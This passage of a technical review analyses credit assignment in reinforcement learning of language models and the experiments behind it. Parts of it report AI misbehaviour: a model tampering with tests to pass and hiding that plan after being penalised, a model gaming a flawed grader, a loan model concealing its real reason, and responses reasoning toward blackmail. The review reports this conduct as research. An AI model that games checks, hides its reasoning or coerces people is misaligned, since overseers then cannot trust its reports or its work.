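In the same example, a token's probability can change in the opposite direction to its credit. Suppose twenty responses turn out exactly as the probabilities predict. Ten pick method A and nine of them succeed, while ten pick method B and one succeeds. With a baseline of 0.5, the choice of A in the one A response that fails has a credit of −0.5. If we set $h \cdot h$ to 1 and leave out the factor $\eta/N$, the self term for that choice is −0.25. The nine successful A responses contribute +2.25, and the ten B responses, with a total credit of −4, contribute +2. The net change is +4, so method A becomes more likely even in the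 response where it failed.

Cheng and colleagues call this token flipping. They measured the log-probability of every token in a batch before and after a single GRPO step. Nearly half of the tokens moved in the opposite direction to their response's credit, and correct and wrong responses had very similar proportions of boosted and suppressed tokens. The pattern appeared in all three models they tested (Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base). It largely disappeared when they updated on correct responses alone.

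Flipping on this scale does not show that the batch assigns credit well. Cheng and colleagues count any change in log-probability above one millionth as a movement, and many weak, unrelated couplings could also move about half of the tokens the wrong way.

A masking experiment by Cheng and colleagues gives more direct evidence for the coupling. They removed selected tokens from the loss and compared a candidate token's probability after this update with its probability after the full update. The boost rate is the proportion of candidates that the removed tokens would have made more likely. It was 50% when the removed tokens were random, and 75% when they were identical to the candidate and the model had chosen them with low confidence. When the removed tokens met only one of these two conditions, the rate was 66% for one condition and 43% for the other.

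This experiment used plain gradient descent because the first step of the Adam optimiser depends almost entirely on the sign of each weight's gradient, which would hide differences in size. The result therefore shows that the coupling exists in the gradient, but is weaker evidence about its size in ordinary training. The last-layer approximation is also rough. Updating only that layer moved about 70% of tokens in the same direction as updating the whole model, compared with around 50% by chance.

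### Whether cancellation favours useful tokens

According to the cancellation hypothesis, tokens that are equally common in correct and wrong responses receive opposing pushes that cancel, while tokens more typical of correct responses keep a net push upwards. The algebra is short. Let $m_i$ measure how strongly response $i$ pushes the weights in some direction, for example towards a particular phrase. GRPO's credits add up to zero within a group, so the total push is

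$$\sum_i A_i m_i = \sum_i A_i (m_i - \bar m),$$

which is proportional to the covariance between credit and the use of that phrase. A phrase that every response uses equally drops out. What remains is whatever went with success in this group, whether or not it caused the success.

Cheng and colleagues tested the hypothesis by comparing a GRPO update with an update on only the correct responses, using the same checkpoint and batch for both. The update on correct responses mainly boosted formatting and template tokens. GRPO boosted those tokens much less and shifted the emphasis to conjunctions, nouns and verbs, which the paper associates with reasoning.

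They also estimated the value of individual tokens. For each sampled token, they generated 256 continuations from the prefix plus the token and 256 from the prefix alone, and took the difference in success rates. Some continuations in the second set began with the same token anyway, so they divided the difference by one minus the token's probability. Boosted tokens had a higher average value than suppressed ones in both correct and wrong responses.

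The gap is small. Cheng and colleagues plot it in thousandths in their experiments on sampling budget, while the standard error for a single token is at least 0.04 when about half of the continuations succeed. The finding therefore applies to averages over many tokens and is weak evidence about any one of them. Any policy gradient step that works should also produce such a gap, because it raises expected reward by making better choices more likely. The measurement confirms that one batch contains some token-level signal, but it doesn't show that the signal comes from cancellation.

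Further experiments varied the conditions:

- **Entropy.** The gap was widest among the 40% of tokens with the highest entropy. It was smaller for a narrower selection, and also when they included more of the tokens about which the model was nearly certain.
- **Sampling budget.** The gap grew as the batch size rose from 16 to 96 and as the number of responses per prompt rose from 1 to 8.
- **Repeated updates.** Further steps on the same batch kept widening the gap.
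- **Mix of rewards.** The gap shrank, and sometimes reversed, when nearly all the responses succeeded or nearly all failed.

The last result matters for hard prompts, where all the responses in a group often get the same reward and so there are no opposing signals to cancel. *ThinkPrior* (2026) gives the probability of this as $p^G + (1-p)^G$, where $G$ is the number of responses and $p$ is the success rate. With eight responses and a success rate of 10%, it is 43%.

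### Keeping opposing responses together

Training software often undoes some of the cancellation by accident. Cheng and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of 128 prompts and split the 1,024 responses into four mini-batches, updating the weights after each one. By default, their software forms mini-batches by token count to spread the computation evenly, which can separate responses to the same prompt. The credits for each prompt then no longer add up to zero within a mini-batch. Later mini-batches cannot fully correct this, because the weights have already changed.

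Their first change, query-preserved batching, keeps all the responses to a prompt in one mini-batch. Their second, reward-balanced batching, collects responses in a buffer until it can select a batch with enough correct and wrong ones. Two of the models required equal numbers of each, and Qwen3-1.7B-Base required at least a quarter of each. *Rewarding the Unlikely* uses a similar buffer that excludes responses with zero advantage but does not balance the rest.

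| Model | Ordinary batches | Query-preserved | Reward-balanced | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 42.3 | 42.4 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 31.9 | 33.7 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.1 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 50.8 |

The scores are average percentages over six mathematics benchmarks. Cheng and colleagues also tested the opposite change, putting correct and wrong responses in separate mini-batches, and performance dropped substantially.

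The 7.2-point gain on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is the least informative of the three because training with ordinary batches collapsed on that model, so much of the gain may come from avoiding the collapse. The two Qwen3 models gained 4.2 and 1.7 points on average, though both scored slightly lower on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination with the two changes combined. The table has one score per configuration and no error bars, so a difference of a point or two could be chance.

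Reward-balanced batching also discards some responses, so each update can require more sampling than in the baseline. To save computation, Cheng and colleagues ran the baseline without Dynamic Sampling, a common technique that filters out groups with identical rewards. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having fewer uninformative responses in each update rather than from balance. Comparing reward-balanced batching with Dynamic Sampling at an equal number of generated responses would separate the two effects.

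## Irrelevant and harmful steps reinforced in successful responses

In the 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that reinforcement learning is terrible. A model may try several wrong approaches before it reaches the right answer, and the update then makes all of them more likely, along with the steps that worked. Karpathy called this noise and compared learning from one final score to "sucking supervision through a straw".

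This accurately describes what happens to a single response. In the three-step example, the bad choice of method B receives +0.5 whenever the response succeeds anyway. But nine in ten responses that pick B fail, so on average B becomes less likely, as the unbiasedness proof implies.

A wrong turn doesn't lower the chance of a correct answer if the model always notices it and recovers. Its true advantage is then zero, so even exact credit would neither encourage nor discourage it.

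### Four ways useless behaviour persists

Incidental behaviour is anything a response does that the update reinforces even though it didn't raise the chance of reward. It can become or remain a habit in four ways, all compatible with the proof.

**Chance** alone can reinforce an irrelevant opener. Suppose 4 of 8 responses open with "Hmm". Each of the four gets +0.5 or −0.5 with equal probability, so their average credit has a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{4} = 0.25$. The true advantage of the opener is 0, and that of the better method is only 0.4. The direction of the error is random in each batch, but the errors accumulate. With a step size of 1, averaging over eight responses moves the opener's logit by about 0.09 per update. After 100 updates the typical total is about 0.9, enough to turn an even split into roughly 70 to 30 (if the success rate stays at one half). No force restores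 the even split, and the updates shrink as one wording becomes dominant, so the habit can last. Another training run would be just as likely to favour "Okay", so comparing runs is a way to distinguish chance from the other causes.

The example gave every choice its own logit, but in a real model the same weights affect many choices. Suppose every increase in method A's logit also raises the logit of "Hmm" by half as much. The update raises method A's logit by 0.2 per response on average, so the logit of "Hmm" rises by 0.1, even though its own credit averages zero. Exact credit would cause the same drift, because the drift comes from correctly reinforcing method A. Cheng and colleagues measured this kind of coupling within a batch, but none of the experiments below isolates it as the cause of a lasting habit.

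**Biased estimators.** As we saw earlier, clipping and division by length can give a useless token nonzero credit on average. Division by the standard deviation can also bias the credit when the correct answer is itself random. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) analyses one such task, predicting the probability of an event. The standard deviation of rewards in a group depends on whether the event happened, so dividing by it weights the two outcomes differently. RLOO's credit remains unbiased on this task.

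If the model already wrote a useless phrase before training, and the phrase doesn't affect the reward, training on average makes it neither more nor less likely. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly notes that training rewards a correct final answer whether or not the answer depends on the passage of reasoning before it. Exact per-token credit would not discourage useless words, but a length penalty would, because they would then lower the reward.

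More accurate credit assignment can therefore reduce the effects of chance and of a biased estimator, but it can't stop drift through shared weights or remove habits that don't lower the reward.

Exploiting a flawed grader is a separate problem because it does raise the reward. Karpathy recalled a language model grader that gave full marks to solutions that trailed off into "dhdhdhdh". Writing that string had a large positive advantage, so exact credit would have reinforced it too, probably faster.

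A single response can contain both irrelevant and harmful steps. *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a forum post, discusses an OpenAI experiment in which a model could pass programming tests by deleting them. After training with a penalty for stating this plan, the model wrote a long apparent attempt at a real solution and then tampered with the tests anyway, which raised the reward. The post's author guesses that the long attempt had once been useful but no longer served any purpose.

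### Does training reinforce reasoning for correlating with reward?

The post argues that much of a trained model's reasoning is a leftover of this kind. It claims that a model may learn a pattern of reasoning because the pattern accompanied correct answers during training, not necessarily because it helped produce them.

Taken literally, this conflicts with the proof. A token can correlate with reward without affecting it only if something else influences both. At a fixed prefix there is no such common cause, because the model computes the next-token probabilities from the prefix and a random draw then picks the token. Any internal tendency toward one answer also comes from the prefix, so it is the same whichever token is drawn. Responses that continue with different tokens can therefore differ in average reward only because of those tokens and what the model writes after them.

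Given the full prefix and fresh samples, the difference between two tokens' average credits therefore equals the difference in their effects on reward. Even if a word such as "clearly" appears mostly on easy problems or after good steps, this doesn't raise or lower its probability on average, because the alternatives at the same prefixes earn the same average credit. The post's claim holds only if one of the four mechanisms above is at work.

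The lack of a penalty would best explain why useless reasoning remains, because a token's effect depends on what the model can currently do. Early in training, writing out a step may raise the chance of a correct answer. Once the model can reach the answer without the step, the step's advantage falls to zero, and nothing removes it. Useless steps could therefore remain even if training never reinforced steps that merely correlate with correct answers.

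### The loan experiments

The post relies largely on *Do models say what they learn?*, an informal study that trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to recommend whether to approve loans. The reward followed a hidden rule, such as approving every Canadian applicant and rejecting every American. Training used GRPO with eight responses per prompt, and the model wrote its reasoning before its recommendation. The model learned the rule within about 150 steps and followed it on 99.5% of 2,000 new applications. It never gave nationality as a reason, though it mentioned nationality in 43.9% of responses, compared with 42.8% before training, mostly when restating the application.

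*Vestigial reasoning in RL* predicted that the trained model would not need its reasoning. Andy Arditi, who worked on the loan study, tested this by forcing the model to start with its recommendation. The study had already taken 1,200 responses whose reasoning didn't mention nationality, kept the reasoning fixed, swapped the nationality in the prompt and let the model recommend again. A follow-up in the comments on *Do models say what they learn?* repeated the swap but let the model add more reasoning before recommending.

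| Test of the trained model | Result |
|---|---|
| Reasoning, then recommendation | 99.5% follow the rule |
| Recommendation first, original instructions | 73.6% follow the rule |
| Recommendation first, instructions that ask for no reasoning | 81.3% follow the rule |
| Nationality swapped, reasoning fixed | about 85% of recommendations unchanged |
| Nationality swapped, further reasoning allowed | 75% of recommendations unchanged |

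Half the applicants were Canadian, so guessing would score 50%. Without reasoning, the model kept only 48% to 63% of its margin over guessing. The post attributes the loss of accuracy to the unfamiliar format and concludes from the second and third rows that the reasoning is vestigial. The format may explain the loss, but no experiment tested this.

In the swaps, however, most recommendations stayed the same. If the model had ignored its reasoning and read the nationality straight from the prompt, every recommendation would have changed, so the recommendation mainly followed the reasoning. The reasoning had come to depend on nationality. For one pair of otherwise identical applicants, the model treated a shortfall of \$1,090 a year as minor for the Canadian and as a serious risk for the American. These sentences hide the real reason but still influence the recommendation, so they don't count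 as useless when assigning credit. The model seems to have learned two partly redundant ways of following the rule.

The study also tried other rules, based on attributes such as age, gender and net income, and measured how strongly explicit use of the attribute correlated with correct answers before training. Training tended to increase explicit use where the correlation was positive and reduce it where the correlation was negative. The changes were mostly small, and the study calls this part preliminary.

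These results are consistent with either correlation or causation. Suppose the rule is to approve only applicants whose net income is negative. An untrained model that mentions net income will usually then approve applicants whose net income is positive, so mentioning it lowers the chance of reward. Exact credit would therefore also discourage mentioning it.

In the comments on *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, one reader doubted that useless reasoning would survive a strong length penalty if the reward otherwise depended only on the outcome and the test inputs resembled the training data. The author agreed that a length penalty would probably remove it, but worried that the model might learn to hide information in the remaining words. Both positions fit the view that useless reasoning survives because it doesn't lower the reward.

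### Tasks where the answer doesn't depend on the reasoning

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, studied a similar question on 40 tasks, mostly with the model Qwen2.5-3B. They defined two measures:

- **Causal importance.** They cut the reasoning off after each token, forced an answer, and compared the probability of the model's final answer with its probability after the full reasoning. The score is the average difference (a Jensen–Shannon divergence). Near zero, the answer was about as likely before the reasoning as after it.
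- **Sufficiency.** They removed the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if both attempts give the same answer.

During training with outcome rewards, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. At the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks.

Yu and colleagues then trained the same model to answer directly, without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the reasoning model's final accuracy was on average 5.3 percentage points lower than the direct model's. On the other tasks it was 18 points higher. The reasoning model therefore kept writing out its reasoning on the first group of tasks even though doing so gave no benefit. The prompt also asked for reasoning, which is another reason for the model to continue.

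Final scores correlated with initial scores at 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency, which suggests that much of the reasoning's character came from the starting model. The results don't show that training reinforced useless steps, because causal importance also falls when a model learns to answer without its reasoning.

One of two changes that improved the reasoning was adding either measure to the reward, which generally raised both measures while accuracy stayed about the same. This changes what the reward is based on, but every token in a response still gets the same credit.

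The other was to fine-tune the model on worked solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini before reinforcement learning. On eight tasks where both measures were near zero, 64 solutions were enough to raise causal importance to about 0.4 by the end of training, compared with about 0.05 without them. With enough solutions, final accuracy also rose, from about 30% to between 50% and 63%. The model had probably rarely produced useful reasoning on these tasks, and steps that never appear in a sample can't be reinforced, however credit is divided.

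### Lucky guesses

A model can also reach the right answer by guessing. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* that the update rewards a guess and a sound derivation equally if both end in the correct answer. If only one of 16 responses to a four-option question is correct, that response gets large credit. But random guessing would produce four correct responses on average, so the lone success may well be luck.

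They use accuracy alone to estimate how many correct answers are guesses, assuming that a model guesses uniformly when it doesn't know the answer. For an untrained model with 0.5 billion parameters, guesses would make up 53% of the correct answers on AQuA, a five-option test, and 23% to 30% on two four-option tests. They also find that 56% of the problems in the MATH training set have answers from a small range, such as integers between −10 and 10.

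However, they misleadingly report that choosing at random among the ten most common answers would score 20.6% on this set. Their data show that the most common answer, "2", is right only 2.69% of the time, and a random choice among ten answers can't be right more often than the best of them. The 20.6% must be the share of problems whose answer is one of the ten, so the random choice would score about 2%.

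Training can make guessing less likely even though it rewards lucky guesses. Suppose a model guesses half the time, with a success rate of 25%, and reasons half the time, with a success rate of 80%. The value of the prompt is 0.525, so guessing earns an average credit of −0.275 and becomes less likely. If all 16 responses guess, their credits add up to zero, so the update has no net effect on the general habit of guessing. It still reinforces the particular letter that was correct, but that helps only on this prompt.

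Their remedy, SignBalance, gives each correct response to a prompt a credit of 1 and each wrong one $-n^+/n^-$, where $n^+$ and $n^-$ are the numbers of correct and wrong responses. These are GRPO's credits multiplied by $\sqrt{n^+/n^-}$, so the two methods differ only in how much weight they give each prompt. Like GRPO, SignBalance gives a correct guess the same credit as a correct derivation, but it shifts weight from hard prompts to easy ones. For example, if 15 of 16 responses are correct, the wrong one gets a credit of −15.

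On the 0.5-billion-parameter model, SignBalance averaged 36.6% over eight benchmarks, compared with 34.2% for GRPO and 36.3% for DAPO, another GRPO variant. The largest gain over GRPO was 6.3 points on SAT-Math, where every reported score is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests a test of 64 questions and a difference of four correct answers. On MATH-500, which has open answers, SignBalance scored three points lower than GRPO. On a 3-billion-parameter model, the average gain shrank to one point. Wang and colleagues picked each run's best checkpoint by its average on the smaller model's benchmarks, which favours methods with fluctuating scores. Less learning from guesses could explain the gains, but so could the shift towards easier prompts.

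### Unlikely tokens in correct responses

*Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines errors inside correct responses. Claude Opus 5.5 marked errors in responses that received positive credit during the first 50 GRPO updates of Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The analysed samples from each checkpoint contained between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens of marked errors. One response, from a larger model, opened with a needless table, garbled formulas and stray Korean words before solving its geometry problem. Its credit was 2.65, which in a group of eight means it was the only correct response.

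The counts confirm that errors in successful responses receive positive credit. Whether training makes these errors more likely depends on how often the same errors occur in failed responses, which were not marked.

Lou and colleagues also ran a small simulation in which they knew the best action at every step. Credit based on each step's own reward beat uniform credit, and the gap grew when sequences were longer, good actions were rarer and groups were smaller. Noise would produce this pattern, but the step-level method also had information that an outcome reward doesn't provide.

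Their method, TACO, reduces the positive credit of tokens that were very unlikely in their context. Let $p$ be the token's probability and $H$ the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. Their formula simplifies to a threshold $\tau = \alpha e^{-H}$, with $\alpha = 0.01$. A token below the threshold keeps only the fraction

$$w = 1 - \lambda\left(1 - \frac{p}{\tau}\right), \qquad \lambda = 0.9,$$

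of its positive credit. Where the model is almost certain of the next token, $H$ is near 0 and the threshold is about 0.01, so a token with a probability of 0.001 keeps 19%. Where the model is torn between ten equally likely tokens, the threshold falls to 0.001. This spares some of the unusual choices that a model makes when it is exploring.

TACO reduces positive credit for very unlikely tokens but leaves negative credit unchanged, so the two no longer cancel. With uniform credit, a harmless token that has a probability of 0.001 and appears equally often in correct and wrong responses gets +0.5 or −0.5, which averages zero. With TACO, it gets about +0.1 or −0.5, which averages −0.2. TACO therefore discourages very unlikely tokens whether or not they are errors, which should make the model's output less random. Entropy was indeed lower and steadier in training with TACO than with GRPO.

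TACO also scored higher than GRPO. Across four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, its average accuracy over eight benchmarks was 2.2 to 3.2 points higher, in three runs each. When training went on for twice as long, GRPO's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination levelled off and then declined, while TACO's kept rising. The improvement depended on which tokens had their credit reduced. On the smallest model, reducing the credit of randomly chosen tokens by similar amounts gave 27.0%, compared with 31.7% for TACO and 28.6% for GRPO. The gains are useful, but they may come from suppressing rare tokens in general and not from identifying the steps that contributed nothing.

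### Correct steps in failed responses

Uniform credit also penalises good steps when a response fails. Wang and colleagues give an example from a GRPO-trained model that had to find the largest factor of 54,321 other than the number itself. The model correctly derived 18,107, which was option C, but then answered B. If this response had come up in training, uniform credit would have penalised every line of the derivation as much as the wrong letter.

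When several rewards score the same response, training can reinforce an error even though one of the rewards penalizes it. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) gives the example of a database query with one wrong column. The credit from the other rewards outweighs the penalty for the wrong result, so the update reinforces the whole query, including the wrong column. The paper's method runs the response through the model twice, once with the information that a grader uses, such as the reference query, and once without it. It then places that grader's credit mainly on the tokens whose predictions change most.

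With a single outcome reward, penalties on good steps average out, as do rewards for bad ones, but on hard problems this can take many samples. Suppose a step doubles the chance of success from 1% to 2%. Responses that contain it still fail 98% of the time. With a baseline of 0.01, the step's average credit is +0.01, and the standard deviation for a single response is 0.14. It takes about 200 such responses for the standard error of the average credit to fall to 0.01, the size of the credit itself.

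## What it means for a token to contribute to the outcome

A step that doubles the chance of success has contributed something, even if the response still fails. But researchers use "contribution" for at least four different quantities, and the same token can score high on one and zero or below on another. The effect of a finer credit method depends on which of these quantities it estimates.

### Four meanings of contribution

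The change in value is the advantage, which compares a token with the current model's average choice at that prefix.

A contrast compares the token with a stated alternative. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of prefix $s$ after adding token $a$. The contrast between $a$ and $a'$ is $Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')$. In the three-step example, method A has an advantage of +0.4, but its contrast with method B is +0.8. With more than two options, the sign can depend on the alternative. If three methods succeed 90%, 60% and 10% of the time, the middle one has a contrast of +0.5 with the worst and −0.3 with the best.

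It also matters whether the model would plausibly have written the alternative. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) took responses in which models reasoned their way to blackmailing someone and inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern. Sentences that were handwritten or copied from other contexts changed the outcome little, while similar sentences that the model itself generated at that point had much larger effects.

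A step's logical correctness doesn't depend on which model continues from it. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) distinguish judging whether a step is correct from predicting whether the final answer will be correct. They located errors in 860,000 solutions both by sampling continuations and by asking a language model to check each step. The two methods agreed on where the error was in only about 40% of cases.

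Sensitivity measures how much the final answer changes, in any direction. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) measures it by generating 100 continuations that start just after a given sentence and 100 that start just before it. From the second set, it keeps only those that replace the sentence with one of different meaning, then measures how far their distribution of answers diverges from that of the first set. A sentence that moves the model from one wrong answer to another scores high, although the value has not changed.

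Even sensitivity depends on how it is measured. When Bogdan and colleagues forced the model to answer immediately after each sentence, calculations had the largest effect. When they let the model continue, plans and changes of direction had more effect than calculations. A plan often determines which calculation follows, but a model that must answer immediately after the plan has no chance to write that calculation.

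### Four hard cases

| Case | Change in value | Contrast | Correctness | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake that the model always corrects | Zero | Zero against the correct step | Wrong | None |
| "Wait" after an error | Positive | Positive against carrying on, perhaps zero against "Hmm" | Nothing to judge | High |
| First of two redundant steps | Zero if the second is certain to follow | Zero unless the alternative rules out both | Correct | None unless both are missing |
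| Correct step that the model cannot finish | Negative | Negative against an easier route | Correct | High |

In practice, models don't always recover, but one corrected its mistake on a problem used by Bogdan and colleagues. It had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplied five digits by four bits to get 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. The proportion of continuations that reached 19 fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model set out to convert the number to decimal first. The forced-answer test didn't detect this change, because an immediate answer at that point would still have been wrong.

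Exact value-based credit would penalise the slip and reward the recovery. If the recovery only restores the value lost in the slip, the penalty and reward cancel, so the model gains nothing by making mistakes in order to fix them.

Labeling steps as correct or incorrect requires a rule for steps that come after an error. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) counts a later step as incorrect if it builds on the error, and as correct if it fixes the error or starts a sound new approach.

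Recoveries also explain part of the gap between value and correctness. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) labelled a step correct if at least one sampled continuation reached the right answer. These labels matched human judgements 61% to 67% of the time, depending on the model that wrote the continuations. Agreement rose by 1 to 10 percentage points when a judge model counted a continuation as a failure if it succeeded only by revising the step. This change makes the labels a better measure of correctness but a worse measure of value, because the model did reach the right answer from that step.

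In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) measured the probability that a reasoning model would begin a new paragraph with "Wait". It averaged 25.8% in wrong responses and 15.4% in correct ones. They interpret the word as a sign that the model is trying to repair faulty reasoning, but do not claim to have established causation.

A helpful word can easily be associated with a lower success rate. Suppose half of all prefixes are correct, and the model succeeds from them 90% of the time whether or not it writes "Wait". The other half contain an error, and writing "Wait" after them raises the success rate from 20% to 40%. If the model writes "Wait" after 10% of correct prefixes and 50% of faulty ones, responses with the word succeed 48% of the time, compared with 65% for responses without it. Comparing responses that continue from the same prefix removes this distortion.

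*Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) reports that blocking words such as "Wait" and "Hmm" throughout a response makes reasoning more efficient while keeping performance acceptable. This doesn't show that each "Wait" has zero advantage. A model that cannot use the word may check its work in other words, and some uses probably don't affect the outcome. Hwang and colleagues found that "Wait" often appears after the probability of the correct answer has already jumped, when the model is only rechecking.

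**Redundant steps.** Suppose a proof succeeds 90% of the time if the model states a certain lemma and 30% of the time if it doesn't. The model states the lemma early with probability 1/2 and, if it hasn't, states it late with probability 1/2. The value, or probability of success, is 0.75 at the start. It becomes 0.9 if the model states the lemma early and 0.6 if it doesn't. The early statement therefore gets a credit of +0.15, and repeating it later gets none. If the model omits the lemma early, stating it late gets +0.3. Shapley values, from game theory, would instead share the credit between redundant steps.

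If the model were certain to state the lemma eventually, the value would be 0.9 throughout and neither statement would receive any credit, even though removing both would cut the success rate to 30%. This is reasonable for training, because there is nothing to gain from making the lemma more likely.

Removing a sentence once and resampling the rest is less satisfactory for explaining a response. Macar and colleagues found that the model often wrote something similar later, so they kept resampling until the content stayed absent, and compared the outcomes of those responses with the original ones. In the blackmail scenario, removing a sentence once had made all types of sentence look about equally important. When the content stayed absent, planning sentences stood out as important, and statements about self-preservation had almost no effect. However, this method selects responses by what the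 model wrote later, and those responses may differ in other ways too, so the result does not isolate the effect of one choice.

A correct step can lower a model's chance of solving a problem. Suppose a model solves an integral by a clumsy method 30% of the time. An elegant substitution is also correct, but the model can complete the resulting calculation only 5% of the time. The substitution therefore changes the value, or probability of success, by −0.25, while a stronger model might succeed with it almost every time. Xie and colleagues call a low score for such a step a false negative. *SCAN* (2025) attributes the low score to mistakes by the model that completes the solution. However, −0.25 is accurate for the current model, because using the substitution more often would lower its success rate.

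### Identifying a contribution from data

A quantity is identified if enough data of the available kind would determine it. Zhang's survey argues that a claim about credit must first specify its terms. Take a unit $u$, such as a token or a tool call, and let $Q_\rho(z, a)$ be the expected reward after taking action $a$ in state $z$ and continuing under a protocol $\rho$. For one action in one state, the survey's contrast is

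$$\Delta_u = Q_\rho(z, a) - \sum_{a'} q(a')\, Q_\rho(z, a').$$

Here $z$ is the complete state just before the unit, and $q$ is the distribution the alternative $a'$ is drawn from. The protocol $\rho$ covers everything afterwards, including the model that writes the continuation, the length limit, the grader and the sources of randomness. Changing any of these defines a different quantity. For example, the elegant substitution gets a different score if $\rho$ specifies a stronger model.

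Zhang's first result is that if we return to the same state, run both actions, and continue under the same protocol, the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of $\Delta_u$. This is because each branch's average reward is an unbiased estimate of its expected reward. Using the same random numbers in both branches can change the noise in the estimate but not the quantity being estimated. VinePPO, which samples continuations from partial responses, relies on this kind of comparison. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses the same reasoning to attribute differences in outcome to the decision made at the restored state.

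Records of past runs can also identify a contrast if two further conditions hold. Given the recorded state, the choice of action must be unrelated to how well each action would have worked, and both actions must have had some chance of occurring. A model that samples tokens on its own meets the first condition if the record contains the full prefix. But a long prefix rarely occurs twice, so the records seldom contain both branches needed to score a particular token.

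The second result is a counterexample in which an agent calls tool X when a hidden fair coin $Z$ is 1 and tool Y when it is 0. The recorded text is always the same, and the reward is always 1. Two different worlds are consistent with this record.

| Hidden coin | Recorded call and reward | Reward for the other tool, first world | Reward for the other tool, second world |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Z=1$ | X, 1 | 0 | 1 |
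| $Z=0$ | Y, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average effect of X over Y | | +1/2 | −1/2 |

In the first world, X always works and Y works half the time, while in the second it is the other way around. We can't tell the two worlds apart from recorded text, actions and rewards, however much we collect, so we can't determine even whether the credit is positive or negative.

The counterexample works only if the hidden variable influences the choice of tool. If the agent could not observe $Z$ and picked a tool at random, comparing average rewards would show which tool was better. The problem arises when the record omits something that affected the agent's choice, such as an image or a stored memory. It doesn't affect a policy gradient computed from the model's complete input.

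Zhang sorts the evidence for credit into four tiers:

1. reruns from a restored state,
2. records that meet the two conditions above,
3. alternative outcomes that a model imagines, and
4. predictions or other proxies.

Critics, process reward models and language model judges are proxies unless researchers have checked them against actual continuations. Proxies may still improve training, but a better benchmark score doesn't show that they measured what caused success.

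### Whether re-feeding a prefix restores the state

When a model writes alone, most methods restore its state by feeding the prefix back in as a new prompt. In the original run, the software processed the generated tokens one at a time and stored the intermediate results (the key-value cache), whereas it processes a re-fed prefix in larger blocks. The two computations are mathematically identical, but rounding depends on the order of the additions and on which other requests the software handles at the same time, so the resulting probabilities differ slightly. Where two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model writes, and the continuations then diverge. Neither re-feeding the prefix nor reusing the stored cache restores anything outside the model, such as a file that a tool has changed.

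Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured the effect on GSM8K at tokens where the model's top two options were close. The credit estimate was the success rate after the sampled token minus the success rate after the best alternative. Matteson computed it three times with the same random seeds, twice from the stored state and once from re-fed text. The disagreement between the two stored-state runs, called the replica noise floor, is how much the estimate varies between nominally identical runs. Only disagreement above that floor counts as an effect of re-feeding.

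In the main experiment, with four continuations per option, the two stored-state runs disagreed on whether the credit was positive, zero or negative for 15.1% of tokens, compared with 33.8% with re-feeding. Both percentages exclude tokens whose estimate was zero in every run. Across six configurations and three models, re-feeding added 14 to 28 percentage points, or 7 to 21 counting only tokens whose first stored-state estimate was nonzero. Most of the changes were to or from zero, and few went from positive to negative. All disagreement disappeared in a run with software whose rounding doesn't depend on the batch, which confirms the cause.

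This seems to be mainly a reproducibility problem. With four continuations per option and a success rate near one half, sampling alone gives the estimate a standard error of about 0.35. Shared seeds hide this error until rounding makes the continuations diverge. Re-feeding may therefore add little error beyond what new seeds would reveal. A fourth run with new seeds would test this. The average shift from re-feeding was −0.011, and its confidence interval included zero.

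Selecting individual tokens is less reliable than averaging over many. Matteson selected tokens with an estimated credit of at least 0.5 in either direction. Of the tokens that either stored-state run selected, 84% appeared in both selections. The overlap with the re-fed selection was 68%. On the smaller model Phi-4-mini, the two overlaps were 63% and 34%. A list of "critical tokens" from a few continuations can therefore be unreliable even without re-feeding. The experiments covered one task and one software engine. Matteson also develops a tool for saving model states, although the paper's first recommendation is the rounding fix, which other researchers developed.

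### What the policy gradient requires

The policy gradient uses the change in value that a token produces under the current model. Subtracting a number that depends only on the prefix doesn't change the average update, so a method can instead compare every possible token at a prefix with the same reference token, as long as the current model writes the continuations.

The reference must not depend on which token the model sampled. Suppose a common token has probability 0.8 and a success rate of 50%, a rare token has probability 0.1 and the same success rate, and a bad token has probability 0.1 and never succeeds. The common and rare tokens both have an advantage of +0.05. If we compare each token with the average of the others, the common token gets +0.25 and the rare one +0.06. With a separate logit for each token, the true gradient raises the rare token's logit by 0.005 per response on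 average, while using this comparison lowers it by 0.01. Matteson's "best alternative" also depends on the sampled token, so it is suitable for measurement but could bias training.

Sensitivity has no sign, so it cannot determine whether training should make a token more or less likely. Rewarding logical correctness changes the goal from reaching correct answers to writing correct steps. A developer may prefer that goal, but a correctness score does not estimate the advantage more accurately.

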